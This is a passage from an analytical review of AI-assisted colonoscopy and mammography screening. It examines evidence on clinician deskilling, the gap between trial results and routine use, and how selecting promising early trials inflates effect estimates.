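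Their advice to measure both is sound, but the Polish data don't show reallocation. Nobody recorded where the doctors directed their attention. If they had been exposing more of the bowel, we would expect a gain somewhere, but neither detection of advanced adenomas nor the detection rate on AI days rose above the earlier level. The doctors also had regular days without AI, so if the fall was real deskilling, those days did not prevent it.

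In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that trainees may learn to wait for the software's marks and never develop a systematic search of their own. A before-and-after comparison of experienced doctors can't detect this failure to acquire a skill. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with CADe later had better quality measures. They compared only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could explain the result.

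In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real. News coverage was often less careful. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, wrote that the Polish study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", although the same article quotes Mori asking for more studies. *Augmentation or erosion* concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the effects are, which fits the evidence better.

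### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for much longer. From January 2021 to December 2023, their hospital in Yokohama had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half examined with CADe and half without. The researchers paired patients from the two groups by propensity score, which estimates from recorded characteristics how likely each patient was to be examined with CADe.

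*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 endoscopists. The researchers classed those with an ADR of at least 25% before CADe was introduced as high detectors and the rest as low detectors. They then tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are drifting up or down.

High detectors kept improving in the rooms without CADe, and low detectors showed no significant change. Both groups did better with CADe. Unaided detection did not decline significantly over three years of working with the software, whereas in Poland it fell within three months.

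The study's length is also its main weakness as a test of deskilling. Doctors can improve over three years through experience, feedback or better equipment. If doctors at a similar hospital without CADe had improved faster, the study would not have detected the Yokohama doctors' relative loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls its result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the CADe system on the research team. The editorial also mistakenly describes the Polish fall as worst among less experienced endoscopists, since every doctor in the Polish study was experienced.

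A letter published the following year, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers, in the rooms without CADe. The letter suggests that CADe may distract doctors with trivial lesions, which would be a harm while the tool is on rather than deskilling. Or the two groups of patients may have differed despite the matching. Invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so a twofold difference could mean that more people with cancer ended up in the rooms without CADe. In that case, the unaided results partly reflect who the patients were.

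### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* tested for both effects in the same doctors. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each aimed to do at least 100 without CADe, then 100 with GI Genius, then 100 after its removal. The researchers expected detection to rise with the software and stay higher without it.

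Instead of the ADR, the researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national quality registry records this without waiting for a laboratory result. They classed seven doctors as inexperienced (100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies) and six as experienced (more than 1,000).

| Colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal |
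|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% (216/678) | 39.5% (257/651) | 36.3% (173/476) |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% (304/1,075) | 26.7% (291/1,088) | 27.2% (284/1,045) |

Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software. Experienced doctors did not, which differs from the average result of the randomised trials. After the software was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

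The inexperienced doctors appeared to keep more than half of their gain after the AI was removed, with an overall rate of 36.3%, mostly because of a change in who did the procedures. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after removal, and all three had started with rates below 30%. If every doctor had repeated their own starting rate, the overall rate in this phase would still have been 35.8%. The researchers' analysis, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, or practically no change.

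The trial can't rule out a moderate loss of skill either. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, that means anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Polish study's interval (0.53 to 0.89) overlaps with this one, so a true odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would be compatible with both studies.

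Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and no group worked without CADe throughout. The inexperienced doctors' procedures in the last phase took place on average about 17 months after those in the first. Doctors at that stage of their careers usually improve in that time, which could have offset some deskilling.

### Why the results differ

None of the three studies included doctors who never used the tool, and they measured unaided performance at different moments.

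| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, seven of them inexperienced |
| Duration | 6 months | 3 years | 3 years and 7 months |
| When doctors worked unaided | Before CADe, then on AI-off days | In rooms without CADe, throughout | Before CADe, then after its removal |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
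| Never-exposed doctors | None | None | None |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No significant change |

The Norwegian researchers, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without the software, so on AI-off days they may still have been searching as though it were on. The Norwegian doctors had lost the software permanently and had time to readjust. Deskilling might then be temporary. This fits the idea of a changed habit, but the Japanese doctors also alternated, for three years, and their unaided detection did not fall. Timing could explain all three results only if something else protected the Japanese doctors, such as their stable routine.

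The studies' different measures may matter as well. The fall in detection in Poland seems to have involved mostly small adenomas, many of which are under 5 mm. The Norwegian researchers would not have counted those, so doctors there could have started missing more of them without any change in the figures. This wouldn't explain the Japanese result, because the researchers there counted adenomas of all sizes.

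More exposure did not go with more deskilling. The experienced Norwegian doctors each did about 180 procedures with CADe, more than four times the Polish average in the analysis, and their detection rate barely changed. If using the software steadily eroded skill, they should have lost more than the Polish doctors. The comparison is loose, because the Norwegian doctors' exposure was spread over a longer period and ended before the final measurement.

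Much longer exposure may have different effects. Lenharo describes a study of accountants who had relied on automated software for more than ten years and, when they lost it, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. That software did the tasks for them, whereas an endoscopist using CADe still steers, looks and decides, so she keeps practising most of the skill. No colonoscopy study has yet followed doctors who used CADe for every patient over many years and then stopped.

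### A comparison group that has changed

Deskilling would also distort trials of the tools themselves. In most trials of CADe, the same doctors examine some patients with the software and others without it, and the unaided group represents normal care. If the doctors have become worse at working without the software, the unaided patients receive worse care than was normal before it, so the trial overstates the software's benefit.

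The Polish data contain the three rates needed to see the effect:

| Polish procedures | Patients with an adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After installation, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After installation, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

A trial run in the second period would have compared 25.3% with 22.4% and reported a gain of 2.9 percentage points from AI. Yet 25.3% is 3.1 points lower than the rate before the software arrived. The two comparisons are linked by a simple identity:

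(aided – unaided now) = (aided – unaided before) + (unaided before – unaided now)

2.9 = –3.1 + 6.0

The left side is the trial's effect estimate. The first term on the right is the change in care since the hospital adopted the tool, and the second is the fall in unaided performance. Because that fall adds to the tool's apparent benefit, the trial could show an improvement even if care had become worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this might explain part of the gain in earlier randomised trials.

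Whether the distortion matters depends on the decision. A hospital without the tool needs the –3.1 figure, which compares care with the tool to current care. A hospital that has used the tool for a year and might switch it off tomorrow needs the 2.9 figure, at least until its doctors regain their skills.

The Polish data do not prove that care got worse. Both differences could be due to chance. Rough 95% confidence intervals run from –1.5 to 7.5 for the 2.9-point gain and from –7.5 to 1.4 for the 3.1-point loss. The researchers' adjusted comparison of AI-assisted procedures with those before installation gave an odds ratio of 0.80, with a confidence interval (0.63 to 1.02) that also includes no change.

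More importantly, the 3.1-point loss compares two different periods, so it has the same problems with the screening suspension and the unknown reasons for referral. Suppose that changes in the patients or the workload caused some of the six-point fall, and affected AI days and AI-off days equally. If they caused 3.1 points of it, a little over half, then care with AI was as good as before. If they caused all six, the tool improved care by 2.9 points and the trial estimate would have been right.

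The ADR with AI on gives some reason to suspect a common cause of this kind. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised the ADR by about a fifth. If the patients had been the same as before and the doctors just as watchful with the software on, that increase would have raised the earlier rate of 28.4% to about 34%. The rate with AI was only 25.3%, and chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a shortfall. Raising the later rate without AI, 22.4%, by a fifth gives about 27%, which is much closer. Whatever lowered detection therefore seems to have lowered it on AI days as well. Different patients or a busier clinic would do that, as would doctors becoming less watchful whether the software was on or off. These data can't separate a change in the patients or clinic from a change in the doctors.

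Zhou notes that extending the argument to other trials would require checking whether the doctors who did the unaided procedures in each trial had already used AI, and for how long. Many trials begin with doctors who are new to the software, so their first unaided procedures should be close to normal care, and any distortion would build up as the trial went on. The pooled gain of eight points is also larger than the six-point fall in the Polish study. Even if every trial's unaided group had lost six points, which is very unlikely, about two points of benefit would remain.

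The comparison group can also improve. If doctors learn from the software's marks what a subtle adenoma looks like, they will find more without it too, as the Japanese high detectors may have done. Suppose the ADR is 30% before a tool arrives and, a year later, the same doctors reach 38% with it and 34% without it. A trial at that point would measure a gain of four points, although the ADR had risen by eight. Penda's randomised trial may have understated the benefit of AI Consult for the same reason, since its control group probably included former users.

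Researchers can't detect either drift from the trial's two rates alone. They would also need each doctor's unaided rate from before the tool arrived. And they would need results from some doctors who never use the tool, to measure how much of any change had nothing to do with it.

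## Why an early effect estimate may not hold in a definitive trial

Clinicians' exposure can change both the care they give with a tool and the care they give without it. Yet researchers who plan a definitive trial, and hospitals that decide whether to buy a tool, often have only an early effect estimate to go on. The argument that this estimate may not hold has four premises:

1. A tool's effect depends on how much exposure its users have had.
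2. Early and later studies observe clinicians at different levels of exposure.
3. Clinicians in early studies are keener, better supported and more aware of being watched than later users.
4. Tools go forward to larger trials because their early estimates were high.

A difference in exposure matters only if the effect depends on exposure, so the argument needs both of the first two premises. Either unusually keen users or the selection of high estimates could make an early estimate misleading even if exposure made no difference.

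### Older software for mammograms

Long before modern AI, radiologists could buy computer-aided detection software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Its benefits in experiments did not carry over to practice, according to Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. They cite a 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues as showing that reading digital screening mammograms with the software took longer than reading without it and led radiologists to call more women back for tests and order more biopsies, but did not help them find more cancers. Fenton and colleagues had published similarly discouraging results from American clinics in 2007.

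This history is a good reason to distrust favourable experiments, but it doesn't show which premise explains it. Experiments differ from clinics in more than users' exposure or enthusiasm. In the Swedish experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, for example, half of the women had cancer, whereas screening programmes find about six cancers per thousand women. Modern AI also differs from the older software and may fail in different ways.

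### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine use

*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that pooled 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR) by 20% in relative terms, so a doctor who would find adenomas in 35% of patients would find them in 42%. With AI, the share of adenomas that doctors missed fell by 55%. Most of the extra adenomas were very small, and doctors also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

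Stanford's health system got a different result when it used GI Genius in routine practice. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system's largest outpatient endoscopy unit had the devices for three months in early 2022, while five other units did not. Doctors switched the software on in 97.2% of eligible colonoscopies. The main analysis compared 619 screening and follow-up colonoscopies by 24 endoscopists with the same number that these doctors had done shortly before. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% before it.

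The researchers then used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change at the five other units. The odds ratio was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56). It was above 1, which favours the software, even though the ADR fell, because detection fell further at the other units after adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the colonoscopy.

The Stanford study's confidence interval is compatible with the full benefit seen in the randomised trials, as well as with no benefit or a modest harm. The trials' 20% relative gain would raise Stanford's starting ADR of 41.8% to 50.2%, an odds ratio of about 1.40, which is inside the interval. The interval therefore doesn't support a statement as firm as Ladabaum and colleagues' that their results "contrast sharply" with those of the trials.

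The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) ran a much larger test. It bought more than 100 GI Genius devices in late 2022 but couldn't afford them for every medical centre. According to a copy of the study's registry entry on MedPath, it gave them to randomly selected centres. This cluster-randomised design randomises whole facilities instead of individual patients. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, note that studies of routine use had generally failed to reproduce the benefit found in randomised trials.

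GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* gives the results, which cover more than 334,000 colonoscopies:

| ADR | Before the devices | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with CADe | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| 97 facilities without it | 51.8% | 51.1% | –0.7 points |

The difference between the two changes is 4.9 points. The article also reports a 22% higher adjusted likelihood of finding an adenoma, but this matches the odds ratio in the table, and the ratio of rates is smaller. Compared with the control facilities, the ADR rose by about 10%, half the gain in the pooled trials. The benefit therefore persisted in routine use but was smaller. Part of the reduction may come from incomplete use, since the study compared facilities with and without the devices and had no record of when doctors switched them on. If doctors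 used them in 80% of colonoscopies, an overall gain of 4.9 points would mean a gain of about 6 points in those colonoscopies.

The VA result also makes Stanford's look less like an exception. Stanford's odds ratio of 1.14 is close to the VA's 1.22, and the main difference is that the VA had enough patients to distinguish its result from no effect.

Other trials in ordinary settings have had mixed results. Seager, Sharp and colleagues ran a randomised trial in routine practice at 12 English hospitals (*Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*), and Healio (2024) reports that adenoma detection rose. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* analysed 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and found adenoma detection rates of 38.4% with computer-aided detection and 37.7% without. A trial abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, with 1,373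 participants, gives rates of 54.7% with it and 53.9% without. Pooling these last two trials with the EndoMind trial gives a gain of about 1 point, with a confidence interval from roughly –3 to 5, well below the average gain of 8 points across 44 trials. But these three trials were selected because their results were disappointing, so their average gain is too low.

### Does the effect change with exposure?

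Penda's figures are some of the best evidence that an AI tool's effect can change as clinicians gain exposure to it, although coaching and software changes coincided with that exposure. Two mammography studies also report results from successive periods, but these point in opposite directions.

The first is the Hungarian rollout by Ng and colleagues, at a screening provider with four sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. If neither wanted to recall the woman but the software flagged her images, an additional experienced radiologist reviewed them. The provider began with a pilot at one site, extended it to all four, and then made the process part of normal care:

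| | First pilot | Extended pilot | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 3,746 | 9,112 | 15,953 |
| Extra cancers found after an AI flag, per 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| The same, at one stricter threshold throughout | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Known cancers that the two radiologists missed | 10 | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, found after an AI flag | 6 | 13 | 11 |

The benefit halved between the pilots and live use, as it would if the additional radiologists had grown tired of the flags. The provider also made the software's threshold stricter before live use to limit the extra work, so it flagged 7.4% of women instead of 11.2%. This change can't explain the halving, because the benefit also halved when Ng and colleagues calculated the results for all three periods at a single, even stricter threshold.

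The last two rows suggest a better explanation. The two radiologists working without AI missed fewer known cancers in live use (0.9 per 1,000 women) than in the extended pilot (2.1 per 1,000). The AI flags led to the discovery of a similar share of the missed cancers in each period (60% to 73%), but in live use there were fewer to find. An effect can therefore shrink because unaided care improves, even if clinicians respond to the tool as well as before.

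Ng and colleagues followed women for only two to nine months, so some missed cancers had not yet been diagnosed. The extended pilot includes the women from the first pilot, which leaves only two independent periods to compare. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 1.4 and 0.7 about 10% of the time. Some of the researchers worked for the company that made the software.

The estimated effect grew in Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect cancers. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the interim result for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a ratio of 1.2 that narrowly missed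 statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a later result of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a rate 29% higher with AI. AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Subtracting the interim figures from the later ones gives roughly 7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5 without for the last 26,000 or so women. We'd expect this if radiologists were learning to work with the software. But the calculation uses rounded rates, and this last group had only about 95 cancers with AI and 60 without, so chance could easily have produced the rise.

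AI tools also differ in how much their effect can change with exposure. CADe marks help only if the doctor acts on them, but part of the effect in MASAI came from using AI to select which examinations a second radiologist read, and that selection works the same way on the first day as after two years.

### Later studies don't always have more experienced users

The argument assumes that clinicians have more exposure in later studies. We can check this by dividing the number of procedures with the tool by the number of clinicians:

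| Colonoscopy study | Type | Cases with CADe per doctor | Difference in ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Routine use | About 26 | –1.7 points (before and after) |
| EndoMind | Randomised trial | About 45 | +1.6 points |
| VA | Routine use, cluster-randomised | At most about 132 | +4.9 points (relative to control facilities) |

The Stanford study can't show that a benefit fades with use, because its doctors averaged only about 26 screening and follow-up colonoscopies with the software, fewer than the doctors in the EndoMind trial. The study is often contrasted with the trials as evidence of real-world results. If its results differ from theirs for a reason other than chance, the reason is more likely to be support or motivation than long exposure.

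The gain rises with exposure in the table, but three studies with different software, doctors and patients can't establish a trend. The VA exposure figure is also an upper limit, because some doctors left the software off. About three-quarters of the 124 VA endoscopists who answered a survey said they used the software in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies.

Researchers sometimes exclude the early period of AI use. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied 17,604 colonoscopies at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, which gradually installed CADe and trained its doctors between June and October 2021. The study left out those five months to get a clean comparison, and found an ADR of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it. That is a reasonable estimate for trained users,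 but not for a hospital's first five months with CADe, which is the period an early live evaluation elsewhere would cover.

Case counts can also be a misleading measure of exposure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study that collected data on 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI software tagged examinations that it scored as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net prompted the radiologist to look again.

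The 110 radiologists who used the AI each did about 3,350 readings with it, far more than any endoscopist in the table. Eisemann and colleagues still describe their data as coming from "a learning phase" and say that results might change as radiologists become more familiar with the software. The small number of alerts supports this view, since the safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations, about 20 per radiologist over 20 months. At that rate, a radiologist who needs 100 alerts to learn which ones to trust would take more than eight years. The company also updated the AI models three times during the study, so some of what radiologists learned may have gone out of date.

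The VA doctors could have shown the effect of several years' use only if compared with colleagues who never had the software, but the VA has since decided to buy it for every facility, partly because of these results. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* mentions a large European cluster-randomised trial that is still under way.

### Keen, supported and watched

Ladabaum and colleagues attribute their result to how Stanford introduced the software. The researchers gave doctors the standard start-up training and taped small reminders to the monitors, but otherwise left them alone and didn't tell them what the study expected to find. Doctors in the randomised trials knew the hypothesis, could see whether the software was on, and must have realised that their work could influence the results for a new technology. Some may have inspected the bowel more carefully when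 the software was running.

Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that doctors at Stanford may have ignored correct marks or dismissed real lesions that the CADe software did not mark. They are most concerned that doctors may have unconsciously exposed the bowel wall less carefully because they felt the software would guarantee a good examination. The software can mark only what appears on the screen, so it can't find an adenoma behind a fold that the doctor never opened up.

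By the formula in the first section (gain = *m* × *s* × *a* – *l*), this lapse would have to be large to cancel the benefit. In the earlier example, an endoscopist who missed a quarter of adenomas alone gained 18 points. To cancel that gain, *l* would also have to be 18 points, so she would have to overlook almost a quarter of the adenomas she would have found alone. A lapse that large would probably have shortened the procedures, but procedure times at Stanford did not change. This is weak evidence, because doctors can look less carefully for the same number of minutes. Still, a smaller lapse combined with chance seems more likely than one that cancelled the whole benefit.

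Being watched can also lower an effect estimate. In a trial where the same doctors treat both groups, observation may make them more careful with every patient. Suppose the endoscopist normally misses 25% of adenomas but misses only 15% while researchers are recording her results. The software then has fewer missed adenomas to catch, and the gain falls from 18 points to 11. Observation makes the estimate too high only when doctors reserve the extra care for patients examined with the tool.

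*Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why trials and routine use may differ. Patients in trials may prepare their bowels better, and doctors may differ in skill, in how well they know the software and in how often they use it. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found a modest gain from CADe in prospective studies but none in retrospective ones. Prospective studies collect data as doctors work, so the doctors usually know they are being measured. The difference in results fits the premise that clinicians behave differently when watched, although retrospective studies also have more trouble finding comparable patients.

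Their own data, from a Melbourne hospital that gave its doctors no formal CADe training as part of the study, complicate the idea that keen users produce high estimates:

| CADe use | Doctors | ADR in the 6 months before | ADR in the 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every procedure | 2 | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Half or more, but not all | 4 | 29.0% | 41.9% |
| Never | 1 | 23.6% | 14.3% |

The two keenest users already had very high detection rates, which did not rise. An early study that recruited only these two would have found no effect on the ADR, while the four less regular users appeared to gain 13 points. The researchers did count more than twice as many adenomas per patient for the two keen users, a difference the ADR doesn't measure. The comparison is weak, since nurses estimated each doctor's use from memory and patients seen after the change were almost four years older on average.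 Among screening and follow-up patients alone, the four doctors' gain shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant. Still, the comparison shows that keen users don't always see a large benefit.

The VA allocated the devices randomly, so enthusiastic facilities could not volunteer for them. The gain was similar for doctors at every starting level, including those who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected doctors with low rates to benefit more. Half of the survey respondents thought the software produced too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

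In PRAIM, the radiologists' choices about when to use the AI made its benefit look smaller than it was. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each could decide whether to use the AI for each examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them did. The list showed which examinations were tagged normal before anyone opened the images. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function they needed for difficult cases. More of the cancers therefore ended up in the group without AI.

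The raw figures were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the radiologists' behaviour by estimating how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given who read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that could plausibly have been read with or without AI. The corrected rates were 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

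More than half of the estimated benefit comes from that correction. Without relying on it, we know that radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers among 260,739 women after accepting a safety-net alert. That is 0.8 per 1,000, close to the corrected difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist may have caught some of them. So the benefit is probably real, but its exact size depends on how well the statistical model describes the radiologists' choices. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

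There is also a small sign that radiologists checked examinations less carefully when the software tagged them as normal. Among these examinations, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the other group (0.23 per 1,000). The lower rate could reflect complacency, or radiologists may have moved the tagged examinations that looked suspicious into their usual program. Any loss is much smaller than the gain from the alerts.

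### How selection inflates early estimates

Developers and researchers can't take every tool into a large trial, so they choose the most promising. Suppose a tool truly raises the ADR by 3 points and the first study has a standard error of 3 points, about the same as in the EndoMind trial of 914 patients. The standard error measures how far a study's estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. Suppose also that a tool goes forward only if its estimate is above 4 points.

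About 37% of such studies would produce an estimate above 4. The average estimate among them is

3 + 3 × φ(*z*) / (1 – Φ(*z*)), where *z* = (4 – 3) / 3

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. With *z* = 0.33, the height is 0.377 and the area to the right is 0.369, so the successful studies average 3 + 3 × 1.02, or about 6.1 points, which is twice the true gain. The studies that fall short average 1.2 points. All the studies together average exactly 3, so the overestimate comes from looking only at the successful ones, not from a mistake in any one study.

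Smaller first studies make the problem worse:

| Patients per group (at an ADR of about 30%) | Standard error | Share of studies that go forward | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 6.5 points | 44% | 8.8 points |
| About 480 | 3 points | 37% | 6.1 points |
| About 4,300 | 1 point | 16% | 4.5 points |

A tool with no effect can also pass the 4-point threshold. With a standard error of 3 points, it has a 9% chance of doing so, and the estimates that pass average 5.4 points. Someone who sees only such an estimate can't tell whether the tool has no effect or truly adds 3 points.

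Selection also tends to make the next trial too small. Researchers who believe that the gain is 6 points might recruit enough patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true gain is 3 points, their chance of a statistically significant result is only about 29%. They would need about four times as many patients, because halving the gain quadruples the required number. The trial may then miss a real benefit, and people may conclude that the benefit faded when it was never as large as they had thought.

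The early estimate for GI Genius was higher than the pooled one. In the Italian trial that helped persuade the FDA to authorise the device, the ratio of detection rates with and without it was 1.31. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* puts the pooled ratio for GI Genius at 1.15 (interval 1.08 to 1.22). The Italian trial was small enough that its result was compatible with any ratio from about 1.0 to 1.7, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. A device whose first trial happened to give a low estimate might not have reached the market so soon, and there might be no pooled estimate for it.

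Selection can also act on study sites. The company behind another randomised CADe trial initially included the VA hospital in Palo Alto, California, in the study it was preparing for the FDA. The FDA had the hospital removed partway through because its doctors already had ADRs above 40%, not because of its results. *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that hospital's results separately. Three of its four doctors found adenomas less often with the software. Adding up the four doctors' figures gives an ADR of 68.5% with the software and 80.0% without it. It is sensible to test a tool where it has room to help, but the main study's estimate no longer covered doctors like these.

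Early estimates may also be too high if disappointing studies are less likely to be published. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that current studies of AI in colonoscopy mostly report positive effects, which could reflect this bias or could mean that the tools usually work.

Selection is more likely to inflate effect estimates when a first comparative trial determines which tools regulators authorise and hospitals buy. Earlier live evaluations without a comparison group, such as the EndoMind pilot, produce no effect estimate to select on. The pooled gain in colonoscopy has not shrunk as trials accumulated. It was 20% across 28 trials and 21% across 44, though the two analyses probably share many trials, and a pooled average changes slowly.

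### Too high or too low

Researchers can't simply discount early estimates, because later estimates are sometimes lower and sometimes higher. GI Genius's ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.15, and the benefit in Hungary halved, but in MASAI the increase in cancers found rose from 20% to 29%, and Penda's reduction in treatment errors tripled. The direction of the change depends on which influences are present and how large each one is.

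An example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a tool adds 3 points to the ADR when doctors are new to it and 5 points once they have learned to use it. A company takes tools forward only if the first estimate, which has a standard error of 3 points, is above 4. The first studies that pass this threshold average 6.1 points, and the definitive trials that follow average 5. The benefit seems to have fallen by about 1 point, although it has grown by 2. A hospital network that tested the same tool with the same doctors, but ran the definitive trial whatever the first result, would average 3 points at first and 5 later, and would see the improvement. If the doctors' unaided ADR had also fallen by 2 points, as it may through deskilling, the definitive trials would average 7 points in both cases, and even the company's early estimates would look too low.

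The outcome that researchers measure can also change between early and late results. The MASAI researchers first reported how many cancers radiologists detected, which they could count soon after screening. The trial's main outcome, interval cancers, took longer to measure. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported results for 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

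The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if the upper limit for the increase in the interval cancer rate was at most 20%, and it was 18%. The trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, but AI-supported screening did catch a larger share of cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer (98.5%).

AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were later only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Eisemann and colleagues raise the same concern about PRAIM, where much of the increase was in cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts. An early estimate of detection can therefore be accurate, and even grow as radiologists gain experience,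 but still be a poor guide to how much patients benefit.

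## Statistical models of learning curves from surgical research

A single early estimate can't show whether a tool's effect rises or falls with exposure. Researchers need results from the same clinicians over many cases, and a way to describe how those results change. Surgical researchers have worked on such methods for decades, because it is hard to choose when to test a new operation. Supporters of the operation call a trial unfair while surgeons are still learning it, and once surgeons have learned it, many are too convinced of its worth to take part.

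*Assessment of the learning curve in health technologies* (Ramsay, Grant and colleagues, 2000) searched the medical literature up to 1999 and found 272 studies that had formally analysed a learning curve. Of these, 95% were case series, which follow a run of patients without a comparison group, and 64% covered a single operator or hospital. Only 22 concerned diagnostic methods, such as reading MRI scans, and none took place in primary care. Most of the statistical methods therefore come from research on manual skill.

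In 165 of the studies (60%), researchers split the cases by experience, usually into halves or thirds of a consecutive series, and compared the parts. Another 33 (12%) tested for a trend across the cases, 25 of them by fitting a line or curve. Six (2%) used a cumulative sum chart. *Learning curves in orthopedic and trauma surgery* (Bouché, Falkenrodt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 216 studies and found that comparing a surgeon's first cases with later ones was still the most common method, used in about a third of them.

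### What splitting hides

The endoscopist in the earlier example acts on 60% of correct marks when she starts and approaches 90% with practice, closing 2% of the remaining gap with each case. Suppose that researchers know these true percentages and split her cases into two halves:

| Length of series | Average, first half | Average, second half | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cases | 73% | 85% | 12 points |
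| 720 cases | 86% | 90% | 4 points |

Both rows show the same doctor with the same learning curve. Her apparent improvement is smaller in the longer series because she does most of her learning in the first 120 cases, and the next 240 dilute it.

Two averages can't show the shape of the curve either. A colleague who improved by a steady 0.2 points per case, from 67% to 91% over 120 cases, would also average 73% in the first 60 cases and 85% in the next 60. By case 120, the endoscopist is within three points of her plateau, while her colleague is still improving at the same rate. A doctor who acted on 73% of marks until a software update at case 60, and on 85% from then on, would produce the same two averages without having learned gradually. Ramsay and colleagues point out that describing a trend takes at least three points.

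They also found that researchers often didn't explain why they split the series where they did. Someone who sees the results before choosing where to split can, even unintentionally, choose the point that makes the difference largest.

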